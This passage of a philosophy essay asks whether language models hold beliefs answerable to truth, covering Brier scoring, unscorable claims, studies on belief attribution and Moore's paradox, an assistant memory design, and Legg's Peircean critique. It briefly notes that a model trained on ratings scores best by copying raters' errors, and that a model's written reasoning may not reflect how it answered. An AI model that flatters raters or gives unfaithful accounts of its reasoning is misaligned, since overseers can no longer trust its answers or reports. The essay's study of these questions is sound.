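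Herrmann and Levinstein give a partial answer, arguing that we can't infer how a system achieves its goal from the goal alone. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, and we still track the truth in many areas because doing so helped. This is a good reply to anyone who says that text predictors can't track truth. Hofweber and colleagues grant that text predictors might, but ask what makes truth the *standard* for their states. The comparison with evolution is a problem for Hofweber and colleagues too. If a state's standard comes from whatever process shaped it, the standard for human beliefs would seem to be reproductive success, and a false belief that helped someone have more children would not be defective.

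As with the vault's reporter, another problem with ratings is that a model scores highest if it copies its raters' mistakes. If training sets the standard, the standard seems to be whatever the raters accept. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that the raters aim at truth and the model inherits that aim, but they would then need to explain how it does so without also inheriting their errors.

### Claims that nobody can score

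Developers can train a model's credences towards the truth only if they can find out what happened. A common way to assess a credence is the Brier score, a penalty equal to

(credence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. A forecaster with a credence of 0.8 in rain gets a penalty of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

The score rewards honesty. If her real credence is q and she reports x, her expected penalty is

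q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on what she reports, and the first is zero only when x = q, so she does best by reporting her real credence. Herrmann and Levinstein note that offering to pay a person by this rule can draw out her honest opinion, but a language model can't receive the money and may not want it. Developers can still train the model to reduce the penalty.

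The elf claim is never penalized, because there is no outcome to score it against. Suppose two models give the same forecasts for 10,000 days of weather, but one has a credence of 0.01 in the elf and the other 0.99. Their total scores are the same, so training on the score would not directly change either credence. Both would depend on what else the models had learned, such as a general preference for simpler accounts of the world.

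Ordinary claims can also be impossible to check. If the only rain gauge on an uninhabited island breaks, no one can check yesterday's forecast for the island, but it still either rained there or didn't.

Training on text doesn't help a language model learn whether the undetectable elf exists. The model can always learn by comparing its predictions with the actual next word. If it reads many stories about undetectable elves, it may become excellent at predicting what people write about them, but it would learn the same things whether or not the elf existed.

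Developers could enter 0 for every undetectable being. The model would learn to deny that such beings exist, but it would be learning the developers' verdict. Someone who accepts the gap thesis might prefer to enter 0.5, to stand for "neither true nor false". But the formula has no number for a gap, so the model would learn to report a credence of 0.5 in the elf, just as a person should report a credence of 0.5 in heads when a fair coin has already landed but they haven't seen the result.

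Coherence can still put some pressure on claims that nobody can score. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. We don't know the answer, but we can check whether a model's credences in "even" and "odd" add up to 1. Suppose that it gives them 0.7 and 0.6. Lowering each by 0.15 would improve its total penalty whatever the answer is:

| Credences in "even" and "odd" | Penalty if even | Penalty if odd |
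|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

This argument works even though nobody will ever count the stars, but it assumes that the number is either even or odd. If "the number is even" and "the number is odd" might both be untrue, a model that gave each a credence of 0 could be right, and the two credences would not need to add up to 1. So anyone who tests a model's coherence on unanswerable questions is assuming bivalence, the principle that every claim is either true or false, for claims that may well make no difference to action.

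### Models on other people's beliefs

A model could have beliefs without understanding what a belief is, as a young child may. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested that understanding by asking 24 models 13,000 questions across 13 tasks.

Suppose a patient writes that she believes antibiotics cure colds, then asks whether she believes it. The right answer is yes, even though the belief is false. On questions like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the user's belief was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about the study, gives drops of only 1.6% for newer models and 15.5% for older ones when the false belief was somebody else's.

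Antibiotics don't cure colds, but it is true that the patient believes they do. A doctor needs to know both facts, because the patient may ask for pills that won't help. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, therefore has separate tasks for checking whether a claim is true and for confirming that someone believes it.

These results don't show that the models lack beliefs of their own. A model that corrects the patient instead of answering her may be relying too heavily on its own information about antibiotics. The results also don't show how well current models would do, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are several generations old.

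In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a puzzle named after G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, yet the sentence is true whenever it is raining and the speaker doesn't realise it. Philosophers usually explain the absurdity by saying that someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and this speaker then denies believing it. The sentence can therefore be true even though nobody could sensibly assert it.

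Zheng and colleagues built such sentences from 200 propositions and asked 12 models whether each made sense coming from a speaker called Robin. On the whole, the models ranked them as people do, below ordinary sentences and above contradictions like "The side gate is closed, but it isn't". Rewording the sentences didn't make the models more likely to accept them, so the models hadn't just memorised a form of words.

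The researchers then changed the situation. Robin's teacher asks her to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. She reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". This makes sense, because she isn't asserting that the gate is closed. The table shows how far the change of situation raised the models' acceptance of each sentence, in percentage points:

| What Robin says | Models with step-by-step reasoning | Without it |
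|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" (first half on the worksheet) | +53 | +40 |
| An ordinary sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" (not on the worksheet) | −4 | +10 |

So most models' answers depended on whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it. Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the models produced these answers by reasoning about Robin's state of mind. They asked each model what Robin would say in each of 12 situations and, separately, which situations she might be in if she had said a given sentence. If a model worked out its answers to the second question from its answers to the first, the two sets would match.

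The models' predictions and interpretations often didn't match. In one situation, Robin has evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes it isn't. Most models predicted that she would call it unsafe and would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is." When given that sentence to interpret, though, they counted this situation as one she might be in. With step-by-step reasoning, the models' interpretations allowed between 27% and 58% of the situations that their predictions had ruled out, depending on the model family.

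Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude from this that the models judge by applying a remembered rule about Moore's paradox. They are cautious about this evidence because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and because they didn't intervene on the models' internal states.

If they are right, the models store a rule about Moore's sentences and an ability to predict what Robin would say, but don't connect the two. The models do use the rule, so it may well count as a belief about such sentences, but they lack the reason behind it.

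Moore's paradox can also arise when a chatbot talks about itself. If a chatbot says "Paris is the capital of France, but I'm a language model and don't believe anything", and it has no beliefs, then both halves are true. The sentence still sounds odd to anyone who takes the first half as an assertion. Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots assert anything. Someone who thinks they don't could hear the first half the way Robin's teacher hears Robin read from the worksheet.

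### Keeping what is useful

A pragmatist can apply the test of use to what an AI should remember. In *Memory as Metabolism*, Miteski (2026) describes a memory for a personal assistant, made up of linked notes about its user. He says the memory is meant to serve one person over many years, not to track objective truth.

The design includes a regular audit of the notes that many other notes depend on. The assistant suspends such a note, answers some old queries again, and checks whether the answers get worse. If they stay the same, the note loses some of its protection against removal. If they improve, the assistant archives it. This is the same kind of experiment as removing a probe's signal, and it has the same weakness. Suppose the assistant has a note that the user is allergic to penicillin, and only one query in 10,000 concerns antibiotics. An audit that repeats 200 typical queries has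 a 98% chance of including none about antibiotics, so the note would probably look useless even though the assistant needs it when she asks about them.

Miteski tries to guard against such losses by weighing several signals, including how many other notes depend on an entry. He also sees the opposite danger, that an assistant which kept whatever pleased its user would become an echo chamber. He therefore proposes that the memory copy the user's vocabulary and work habits but compensate for her entrenched errors. He admits that the memory may still reinforce her false beliefs, and he reports no results from a working version.

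To compensate for an error, the assistant needs some idea of what is false, not just of what the user finds helpful, so even this memory can't do without truth altogether. Usefulness is the right test for what to keep. If the assistant deletes a note that the user's first bicycle was green, it saves some space, but the claim is still true.

Pragmatists can also choose concepts by their consequences. One definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and another is the speed at which a system learns new skills. Suppose one AI performs 90 out of 100 tasks after a million practice examples of each, and another performs 60 after ten examples of each. The first is more intelligent judged by results, but the second may be more intelligent judged by speed of learning. A factory whose work never changes should care about results, while a rescue team that faces a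 new problem every day should care about speed of learning. The factory and the team gain nothing by arguing about which is real intelligence, just as the two people in the forest gained nothing by arguing about "sound".

This is good advice, and Herrmann and Levinstein follow something like it when they choose standards for "belief" partly because they are useful to researchers. But once people have settled on a concept, its usefulness doesn't determine what falls under it. Whether Model A uses its signal is a matter of fact, even if nobody needs to know.

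### Legg's Peircean criticism

In *Peirce and Generative AI*, Catherine Legg questions whether language models grasp meanings at all. Legg starts from Peirce's division of signs into three kinds. A symbol, such as the word "city", stands for its object by convention. An index is directly connected to its object, as a pointing finger is to what it points at, or a yellow sky is to the bushfire that caused it. An icon shares its object's structure, as a map does.

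Legg illustrates how they work together with an imaginary pink beetle. Its discoverer names the specimen in front of her, which ties the name to a real thing. She describes its colour and behaviour, and other biologists find more specimens and correct her description. The name gradually acquires a general meaning that supports predictions. Logic also constrains their descriptions, since a beetle that is pink all over can't also be green.

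Legg argues that language models are very good with symbols because they learn in fine detail how words go together. But in Legg's view they lack the indices that would make them answerable to particular objects, and the logical structure that would make them reject contradictions. Legg cites an exchange in which ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself, then wrote that there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. Legg concludes that language models, as currently built, are not inquirers.

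The evidence about logic is now weak. Besides the exchange about Romeo, Legg cites tests of propositional logic on two old models, ChatGPT, which scored 48%, and GPT-4, which scored 64%. The point about indices is stronger, but it depends on how people use a model. If a model writes a program, runs it and reads the error message, the result can show that the model was wrong. That looks like the kind of contact with particular things that Peirce wanted, though it is much narrower than a biologist's contact with beetles.

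The criticism also concerns what models are, so it leaves open whether their sentences are true. A railway timetable doesn't inquire into anything, but it can still give the wrong time for the last train and leave the passengers who rely on it stranded.

Legg comes closer to the meaning thesis when discussing the biologist Craig Venter, who found thousands of unknown kinds of bacteria by automated sequencing of seawater. Legg says that these sequences at most plant some new indices, and that the exercise is meaningless if no community studies them further. This seems right if it means that nobody learns much about bacteria from a string of letters in a database. But biologists already understand the sentence "a bacterium with this sequence lives in this water", because they have used all its parts elsewhere. If nobody studies the record for a century, and a biologist then finds the same bacterium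 in a sample frozen during Venter's voyage, she will learn that the record was right all along.
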